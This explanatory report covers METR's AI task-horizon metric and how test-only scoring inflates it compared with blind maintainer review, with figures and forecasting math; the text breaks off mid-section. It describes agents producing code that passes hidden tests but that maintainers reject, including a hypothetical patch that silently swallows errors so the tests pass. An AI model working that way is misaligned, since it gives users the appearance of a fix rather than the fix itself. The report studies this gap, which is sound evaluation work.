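# How test-only scoring affects AI task-horizon measurements and forecasts of automated software work

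## How a test result becomes a time horizon and then a forecast

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands, so it can work through a programming task in many steps on its own. Since March 2025, the best-known measure of how good these agents are has been the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, calculates for leading models. If a model has a time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The longest time horizon of any model has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and many people extrapolate this trend to estimate when AI will automate software engineering, or AI research itself.

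An agent attempts a task, and a program checks the result and returns a pass or a fail. Repeated attempts at many tasks give success rates. METR fits a curve to these rates and uses the curve to estimate the model's time horizon. Forecasters then extrapolate the trend in horizons across successive models.

### From a bug report to a pass or a fail

Programmers keep a project's code and the history of every change to it in a shared repository. To change the code, someone opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits, usually with a short explanation. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes into the repository, then merges the request, sends it back for more work or closes it. Many pull requests also add unit tests, which are short programs that run one piece of the code on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. Tests usually run quickly and cost almost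 nothing to repeat, so benchmark builders favor them.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents, relies on such tests. Its tasks come from large open-source projects such as matplotlib, a plotting library, and django, a framework for building websites. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a human programmer has already resolved in a pull request. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix, but not the tests that accompanied the fix. When the agent stops, a grading script runs those tests on the agent's code, together with older tests that passed before the fix. The score depends only on whether the tests that the human fix repaired now pass and the older ones still do.

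In a hypothetical example, a user of a plotting library reports that saving a chart crashes when its legend has no entries. The programmer who fixed the bug added a two-line check for an empty legend and a unit test that saves such a chart and confirms that a file appears. An agent might write the same two lines, or it might wrap the whole legend-drawing routine in a handler that silently ignores every error. With the handler, the chart saves and the programmer's test, which is hidden from the agent, passes. The older tests also pass, because their legends never caused errors. But if a legend later fails for an unrelated reason, the user will get a chart with no legend and no error message. The two patches get the same benchmark score, even though a maintainer who read the second would very likely reject it.

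Test-based scoring means grading an agent's work only by whether it passes checks written in advance, usually unit tests. METR calls this algorithmic scoring. In holistic review, the alternative, a person judges whether the whole change is acceptable, including its own tests, documentation and readability. A change is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it as it stands. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its horizon results, that agents' performance drops substantially under holistic scoring.

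METR's headline figures rest on the same style of grading as SWE-bench Verified, though they come from different tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time-horizon metric, used three sets of tasks, all scored automatically. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning engineering problems that take eight hours each. The team wrote the remaining 66, which are single-step tasks of 30 seconds or less, to place weak early models on the same scale. One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out which of four file names is a shell script. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules worked out from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for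 testing trading strategies run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions.

Some of these tasks produce a numeric score instead of a pass or fail, so the team set thresholds. On HCAST, the agent has to reach the same target score as the human who tried the task. On RE-Bench, it has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Every attempt is then recorded as a success or a failure, and the data no longer include the quality of the code.

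### From success rates to a horizon

METR measures how long a task is by paying people to do it. The testers are professionals in software, machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions as the agents. They made over 800 attempts at tasks in the original suite, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the human times for 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable measurements.

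The choice of people to time matters a good deal, because METR's testers start with no knowledge of the particular code. When Kwa and colleagues tested a handful of real pull requests from METR's own repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. A two-hour task in METR's sense therefore takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, but may take an engineer who knows the project a fraction of that.

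Failed attempts also drop out of the average, and on HCAST and RE-Bench only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of growth changed much less, by under 10% in every variation, but the analysis could not test what happens if METR's stronger testers tended to take the harder tasks.

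With a human time for each task and a success rate for each model on each task, the horizon comes from a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P(t) is the predicted chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human time t. The fitting procedure picks the values of h and b that best match each model's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how fast the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

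For a model with a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, the formula predicts success on 86% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 65% at one-hour tasks, 35% at four-hour tasks and 23% at eight-hour tasks. The success rate falls gradually on both sides of the two-hour mark, so the model fails at many shorter tasks and succeeds at some longer ones.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success. Setting P to 0.8 and solving gives a length of h × 2^(−1.39/b), which for the model above is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the gap can be wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated that model's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%. That ratio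 implies a slope near 0.4, which is so flat that a modest change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found it almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look alike on the chart. Outside that range, the relation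 was close to the straight line that METR assumes, so the assumption is less of a concern for the leading models, whose horizons are now far beyond 30 minutes.

### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a human would need for a task, used as a measure of its difficulty. News reports often take the figure to mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours, which the horizon does not measure. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they write in one go what a person would build up piece by piece.

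The 50% success rate behind a two-hour horizon applies to tasks in METR's suite, not to all jobs that take two hours. The suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and security problems with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The 50% is also an average over very uneven results within the suite. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

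### The trend so far

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. The points lay close to a straight line from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, with 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. As a check, they ran the same analysis on SWE-bench Verified and again found exponential growth, with a doubling time of around 70 days. They suspected that this was faster because the benchmark's time estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code, make the easier tasks look too short.

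In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite, now called TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists TH1.1's 228 tasks as 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the 66 very short actions.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with TH1 values for the oldest models) |
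| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Measured growth in time horizons since 2023 was about 20% faster on the new suite, mainly because the set of tasks had changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. METR judged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The measured growth rate therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes, even when the grading stays the same.

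By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. The human completion times for most of the long tasks were also guessed rather than measured. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

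On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update built on a new task suite, TH2. The full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. TH2 contains more open-ended work, and tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old suite. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where a task calls for judgment. The summary gives four months as the doubling time on the earlier chart, which matches the TH1.1 figure for the years since 2023. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was closer to seven months.

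### From the trend to a date

To forecast when AI will reach a given time horizon, researchers count the doublings needed to get there from today's horizon and multiply by the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, so reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.8 doublings. That would happen at the start of 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, and in early 2028 if each takes 196. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon spans more than three and a half doublings, so the starting point is about as uncertain as the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues, working from the models of early 2025, had forecast a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

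Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, made a prediction of this kind in January 2026. The leading model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she set her median guess higher, at 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared within weeks, with a measured horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) writes that she did not take that figure literally because the measurement was so noisy, but she concluded that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

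Forecasters usually attach a range to such dates. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic study of coding agents, extends METR's line to the working day, week, month and year, and recalculates it 10,000 times with different selections of models. The study states that the resulting bands reflect variation between models but not uncertainty about the tasks. The bands would not reveal a grading error either, because the points would still fall on a line if every model passed tests with code that a maintainer would refuse.

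If test-only scoring makes the success rates too high, the fitted curve lies too far toward long tasks and h is too large. When the error inflates every model's horizon by the same factor, correcting it lowers the trend line without changing its slope, and every predicted date becomes later by the same amount. Even a tenfold exaggeration is only 3.3 doublings, which is just under two years if horizons double every 207 days, or about ten months if they double every 89 days. Kwa and colleagues relied on this when they argued that their long-range conclusion would survive an error of that size. If the exaggeration grows as tasks get longer or as models get better at passing tests, the slope is also wrong, and the delay is longer for dates further in the future.

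Some critics think the second case holds. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, he gets extrapolated horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and he argues that the gap is widening. His comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the grader, because METR's testers are also slower than a company's own specialists and real assignments are less tidy than benchmark tasks. By reading code, reviewers can answer the narrower question of how much of the work that passes the tests a maintainer would accept.

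## How often maintainers reject code that passes the tests

METR has twice compared test scores with human review of the same code. In August 2025 its own researchers read a handful of changes by one model. In March 2026 it published a larger study, in which maintainers of three widely used Python projects reviewed hundreds of changes by five models without knowing who had written them.

### A small review in August 2025

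A trial that METR had just finished prompted the earlier study, *Research Update*. Experienced open-source developers in the trial took longer to do their work when they could use AI tools. This was surprising because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour, and many of the developers' tasks were about that long. *Research Update* examined one possible explanation, that automatic scoring leaves out much of what a real project requires.

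The researchers took 18 issues from the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a standard library for JavaScript with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. The researchers used only issues whose human fix came with unit tests, and started with the quickest. They gave the agent a working copy of each project as it stood before the fix, and read every issue to make sure that solving it required no private knowledge.

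The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with basic tools for reading and editing files and running commands. It did not see the tests from the human fix. The researchers excluded the attempts in which it found the fix itself on GitHub. It passed all the tests in 38% of the remaining attempts (±19 percentage points). METR considers this similar to the model's 50% success rate on one-hour benchmark tasks, so getting the core function right was probably no harder here than on the benchmark.

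For each issue, the researchers then picked one attempt at random and read the whole pull request to judge whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. They skipped three issues for lack of time. None of the 15 pull requests they read was mergeable, although four had passed the tests.

| Problem | Changes that passed the tests (4) | Changes that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
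| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 75% | 89% |
| Errors in formatting, linting (automatic style checks) or data types | 75% | 73% |
| Other code quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 50% | 64% |

Every pull request had at least three of these five problems. A faulty core function, which the human-written tests are meant to detect, was far more common among the changes that failed those tests. The other four problems were about equally common among changes that passed and changes that failed, so in this small sample, passing the tests had little connection with the quality of the rest of the work.

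One of the passing changes added a function called forEach to stdlib-js. The function calls another function once for every element of a list-like object. If the object has its own forEach method, the new function should use that. Otherwise it should loop over the elements itself, including those of "accessor arrays", which a program can read only through a special function. The project's developer wrote six tests. Four add up the numbers 1 to 4, stored in four kinds of list, and check that the total is 10.

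The agent's code has the same structure as the developer's but behaves differently in two ways. It returns the list, whereas the developer's version returns nothing. It also skips empty slots in ordinary arrays, while the developer's version calls the second function on them. The issue does not specify either behavior, no test covers them, and the reviewer did not count them as faults in the core function. The change was unmergeable because the agent had not written adequate tests of its own, the documentation fell short of the project's standards, and there were formatting errors. In two lines, for example, the agent left out the spaces that the developer's code always has inside parentheses. The reviewer estimated that a person would need 30 minutes to fix these problems.

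Another change that passed the tests cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The agent's version worked but was longer than the developer's. It did its own counting, although the library already had a function for that, and checked its inputs more than it needed to. The estimated repair time was 15 minutes.

The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one of the 15 pull requests mergeable, and 26 minutes for one of the four that had passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers took to complete an average issue. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original fixes.

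Four passing changes are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. If maintainers accepted half of all passing changes, they would still reject four in a row one time in 16. METR's chart originally showed a confidence interval from zero to zero, which the researchers later corrected. The reviewers were METR staff who knew that an AI had written the code. Both projects are large and mature, with very high standards for tests and documentation, and agents may do better in projects with looser standards.

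Poor instructions might explain only some of the missing work. The researchers instructed the agent to run the project's linting steps, test its solution and add its testing code to the pull request, but about three-quarters of the changes still had formatting, linting or typing errors. The researchers did not ask for documentation, and they had spent only a few hours on the prompt. They thought that project-specific instructions with good examples could help close the gap.

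### The maintainers' blind review in March 2026

For the second study, METR recruited four active maintainers, who decide what code their projects accept, by email. The Decoder names the researchers as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects are among the 12 in SWE-bench Verified and supply 95 of its 500 issues. The five models' test scores on those 95 issues were close to their scores on the full benchmark, so the sample does not look unusually hard or easy. The maintainers earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

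The AI changes came from existing runs by the research institute Epoch AI with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. For the main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It used the other 31 changes to check this assumption. They covered 27 issues, only one of which had a change that failed the tests but that a maintainer would accept. Correcting for such cases barely altered the results.

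The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of their own projects, so the review looked much like their normal work. They could accept a change or ask for revisions. For each rejection, they gave a main reason and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable.

The team mixed 47 of the original human fixes in with the AI changes. The projects had merged all 47 long before, but the maintainers accepted 32 of them, or about 68%. METR treats the 15 rejections mainly as noise, because a different maintainer looking at the same code years later may want something else. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

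This 68% is the golden baseline, and METR divides every acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the model's adjusted rate is 50%, because the same reviewers would have accepted only 68% of fixes that were good enough to merge. Test scores need no adjustment because every human fix passes the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while maintainers accepted about 23% of their changes, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers rejected about six in ten of the changes that had passed the tests. After adjusting for noise, the share was a little over four in ten, which METR rounds to roughly half in its summary.

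The standard error does not include the uncertainty in the baseline, which is based on only 47 changes. The baseline's 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and across that range the average gap would vary from about 16 to 30 points. The gap would be hard to dismiss, but the published standard error understates the uncertainty about its size.

The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human fixes, which were already part of the projects they work on. That would have raised the baseline and made the AI changes look worse by comparison. They may also have recognized AI-written code by its style. In a survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), code reviewers rated how willing they were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed the project's automatic checks. For changes that only added tests, 81 reviewers rated the AI-written version lower than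 the human one and 39 rated it higher. For refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does, 146 rated the AI-written version lower and 21 rated it higher. If METR's maintainers shared this attitude and guessed who had written a change, they would have judged the AI's work more harshly than its quality deserved.

Projects normally use continuous integration, which runs tests and style checks on every proposed change, but the team could not keep it working on such old versions of the code. It told the maintainers that the changes had passed a grader built from tests, and asked them to do their best without the usual tools. The maintainers may therefore have rejected more changes out of caution, or missed style errors that the tools would have flagged. But they reviewed the human fixes under the same conditions, so comparing the results with that baseline should correct for much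 of the effect.

METR also made the review more lenient than normal by telling the maintainers not to hold missing tests against a change, because the agents' instructions had not asked for proper tests. In August, inadequate tests had been the most common fault, affecting 14 of the 15 pull requests. Maintainers applying their project's full rules would probably have rejected more of the AI changes than the March figures show.

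Each maintainer also reviewed several models' solutions to the same issue. This could have made them stricter or more lenient over time, but the researchers found no sign of either.

### Why the maintainers rejected working code

Maintainers rejected some changes that passed every test because the changes did not fix the reported problem, or fixed it but broke something else. They rejected others mainly for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions.

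The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 issues, up from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers accepted many more of its changes. They also found more changes that passed the tests but did not properly solve the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but its acceptance rate hardly rose. It passed on some issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, but maintainers often rejected that code for its quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63, and its improvement over Opus 4 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

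A maintainer may also reject code that does exactly what the issue asks for. *SWE-Gate* (2026), which introduces a benchmark built from code review comments, describes a contributor who provided the requested behavior by changing an interface that other people's programs relied on. The reviewer pointed out that those programs would break and recommended adding a new parameter instead. The original version could pass a test of the new feature and still be unacceptable. The researchers turned such comments into tests that run separately from the functional tests. Better tests could therefore detect some of what maintainers object to, if someone has anticipated the objection.

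Human contributors can usually revise a change in response to comments like this one and resubmit it, sometimes more than once. Most of the human fixes in the golden baseline probably went through that process, whereas the agents had one attempt and no feedback. For this reason, METR does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards. The agents' lack of a chance to revise is a good reason not to use the 24 points to compare AI with human developers. It matters less when comparing maintainers' decisions with test scores, because the tests and the maintainers judged the same first attempts.

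It is unclear how much a second attempt would help. METR suggests a study comparing how long AI agents and people take to finish a change, including review and revision. Such a study would also count the maintainer's time, which an acceptance rate leaves out.

### Whether the gap widened with newer models

The five models came out between mid-2024 and late 2025. Both measures improved over that period, but the adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. METR considers it only weak evidence that progress is slower by the maintainers' standard, partly because the result depends so much on which data are included. The table gives standard errors in parentheses.

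| Data | Average gap, in points | How much slower acceptance rose, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn issues only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx issues only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest issues only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

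The average gap is large in every row, but the trend varies widely. Limiting the analysis to models that led the field when they came out removes only GPT-5 from the five, yet it cuts the difference in yearly progress to 4.1 points, with an error three times as large. In scikit-learn the trend reverses, with acceptance rising faster than test scores, though the error is again large. The trend is clearest in Sphinx and pytest, but each of those projects had a single reviewer, so one person's taste could explain much of it.

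Even if the 9.6-point difference is real, it would not show that maintainers accept a shrinking share of the code that passes. When test scores rise and the accepted share stays the same, the gap in points still widens. The figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. If maintainers had always accepted 58% of passing changes, acceptance would have risen by about 16 points a year, slightly less than it did. The data are therefore compatible with a constant share, but they are too noisy to rule out a falling one.

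### Results for the models of 2026

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the blind review, dates from September 2025. Epoch AI's runs also used an older agent setup, which the institute upgraded significantly in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. METR notes that scores from the older setup tend to be lower than those AI companies report for their own models, but guesses that the setup lowered test scores and acceptance rates about equally.

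Nobody appears to have repeated the blind review with models from 2026. The closest substitutes are benchmarks whose grading includes requirements that maintainers or other experienced engineers wrote in advance. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, publishes one called FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each of its tasks, which come from projects they maintain. For every task they listed criteria and marked as blockers those that would make them refuse a change outright. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Other solutions are scored on how many of the criteria they meet, weighted by importance. Programs check some of the criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. Unlike METR's maintainers in March, FrontierCode's graders also consider the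 agent's own tests. They run those tests on the original code, where the tests must fail, to confirm that they detect the problem.

In one task, the agent has to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function, which adds the word "warning" and prints the message to the error output. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function only for the first and printed the rest directly to the error output. This is a blocker under the task's criteria. The user sees the correct output, but if someone later changes where the function sends its messages, the first line of each of these warnings will go to one place and the rest to another.

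FrontierCode also gives some evidence on whether better prompting would close the gap, because its prompts include each project's rules for testing, linting and style. Even with those rules, Opus 4.8 scored only 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, the best results of any model in June 2026. Lu and colleagues do not report scores for prompts without the rules, so it isn't clear how much the rules helped.

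Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, scored 17.7%. The same three models were much closer on version 1.1, at 54.6%, 53.3% and 44.2%.

FrontierCode's scores are not acceptance rates, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. The share of solutions that clear the blockers is therefore at least as high as the score, and may be much higher. The blockers also include ordinary functional tests, so a low score may mean only that the code did not work. Unlike METR's comparison, FrontierCode's published scores do not isolate the changes that pass the tests and then fail review.

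Cognition's standard may also be stricter than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found subtle faults in the merged change. No group of human programmers has taken the test blind, so there is no equivalent of the golden baseline. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the subject, and outside checks are limited. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page uses scores from Cognition's leaderboard and labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

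*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a benchmark from another source, reports somewhat higher scores. It tested seven models on 100 tasks from 87 open-source projects. Practicing engineers wrote the requests, which have a median length of 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines of code. The graders give partial credit, but they also include blockers for faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge a change. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46.5%. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs, so the models were less reliable than these averages might suggest. Because Pigott chose tasks that were hard for current models, the scores don't show what share of a 2026 model's test-passing changes maintainers would accept on ordinary issues.

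## How a lower acceptance rate shortens the horizon

In an appendix to its March 2026 study, METR converted the maintainers' decisions into time horizons. For each of the five models, it fitted one curve to the test results and another to the maintainers' decisions. SWE-bench Verified's annotators estimated the human completion times.

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers | Ratio |
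|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | 6 |

METR writes that the tests overstate the horizon roughly seven times, but this figure describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. Across the five models the ratio runs from 2 to about 20. GPT-5 drops from second place to last, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fits its weaker code quality. Rounding also matters for horizons this short. A horizon printed as two minutes could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so GPT-5's true ratio could lie anywhere between about 15 and 26. (METR's chart gives the average difference between the two horizons as 27.5 hours. The unit is almost certainly a slip, because the horizons in the table differ by 27 minutes on average.)

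Success rates fell much less than horizons did. The average success rate was 58% under test scoring and 23% under maintainer review, or 33% after the adjustment for noise. That is a drop by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5, while the median horizon ratio is about six.

### Why a few percentage points cost so much time

Stricter grading lowers the success curve, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The shallower the curve, the further the crossing point moves.

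METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, imply a slope b of about 0.405. At that slope, halving the length of a task multiplies the model's odds of success (its successes per failure) by 1.5. If stricter grading cut the success rate on 289-minute tasks from 50% to 40%, the odds would fall from 1 to two-thirds. Halving the task length would bring them back to 1, so the model's 50% horizon would be half as long.

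In general, the task length at which a model succeeds at a rate p is

t(p) = h × 2^(ln(1/p − 1)/b)

where h is the 50% horizon. The Opus 4.5 readings serve here only as an illustration. They come from the old task suite, on which the upper confidence limit for the 50% horizon was 4.4 times the estimate, according to METR (2026).

Slopes this shallow are not unusual, though. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.41. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on METR's tasks barely changed over a wide range of lengths. It also notes that only 14 tasks in the old suite took between one and four hours, the range where the horizons of 2025's leading models fell.

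Kwa and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity when they made the grading more lenient by keeping partial scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about an hour to nearly two. They thought this overstated the ability of recent models, because averaging half marks is easier than matching a human half the time.

### If maintainers accept a fixed share of passing changes

The simplest assumption about review is that maintainers accept the same share c of passing changes at every task length. They then accept half of a model's attempts at the length where the pass rate is 0.5/c. Putting that rate into the formula gives

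new horizon = h × 2^(ln(2c − 1)/b)

If maintainers accept 70% of the passing work (c = 0.7), the pass rate has to be 71% for them to accept half of all the work. For Opus 4.5's older readings, this shortens the horizon by almost 80%, from 289 minutes to about 60. With the same slope, the horizon would be 197 minutes if c were 0.9, 121 minutes at 0.8 and 18 minutes at 0.6.

At c = 0.5 or below, no 50% horizon exists, because maintainers would accept at most half of the model's changes even on tasks so short that it always passes the tests. Just above 0.5, the horizon is very sensitive to c. Lowering c from 0.6 to 0.55 cuts Opus 4.5's horizon from 18 minutes to under 6.

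METR's results fall on both sides of the limit. Maintainers accepted about 40% of passing changes before the adjustment for noise and 58% after it. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as good enough if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 59% of passing changes met that standard even without the adjustment. Whether a 50% horizon exists can therefore depend on what counts as acceptable.

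If c is 40%, the fixed-share assumption implies that none of the five models has a 50% horizon on average. METR's appendix still gives one for each because the horizons come from fitted logistic curves, which always climb from 0 to 100% and so must cross 50% somewhere, even if that point lies outside the data. The two-minute horizons of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are shorter than the 3.9 minutes that Kwa and colleagues assigned to SWE-bench Verified's shortest category of tasks, so GPT-5's ratio of 20 depends on extrapolation.

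Other curves could be used in place of the logistic. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI models on a set of mathematical programming puzzles, calls the logistic a convenient form that does not describe how a model's reasoning breaks down. The study also tried exponential decay, in which each additional minute of human time lowers the chance of success by the same proportion. On those puzzles, the two curves gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. But a lower acceptance rate shortens the horizon much less under exponential decay. Accepting 70% of passing changes cuts it by half, to 140 minutes in the Opus 4.5 example. However, exponential decay fits Opus 4.5's readings poorly, because it implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes instead of 27.

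The 27-minute figure may partly result from the curve fitting. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explains that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, on which a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success. These failures make the fitted curve too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR demonstrated this by refitting the curve with every task under 15 minutes counted as a success for Claude Opus 4.6. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Of the methods METR compared, a single slope shared by all models best predicted results on tasks held out of the fit.

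For Opus 4.6, the shared slope is about 0.58 and the 50% horizon is about 8.4 hours. If maintainers accepted 70% of its passing changes, that horizon would shrink by a factor of 3, to 2.8 hours. With the model's own shallower slope, the 50% horizon is 12 hours and would shrink by a factor of 4.7, to 2.6 hours. The horizons for accepted work are nearly the same because both curves give a 71% pass rate at similar task lengths. For a given acceptance rate, the horizon for accepted work is therefore more certain than the factor by which test scoring exaggerates it.

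### If review lowers the odds by a fixed factor

Maintainers might instead accept nearly all passing changes on trivial tasks and a smaller share on long ones, where more can go wrong. A simple way to represent this is to divide the odds of success by the same factor at every task length, which means subtracting a constant d from their logarithm:

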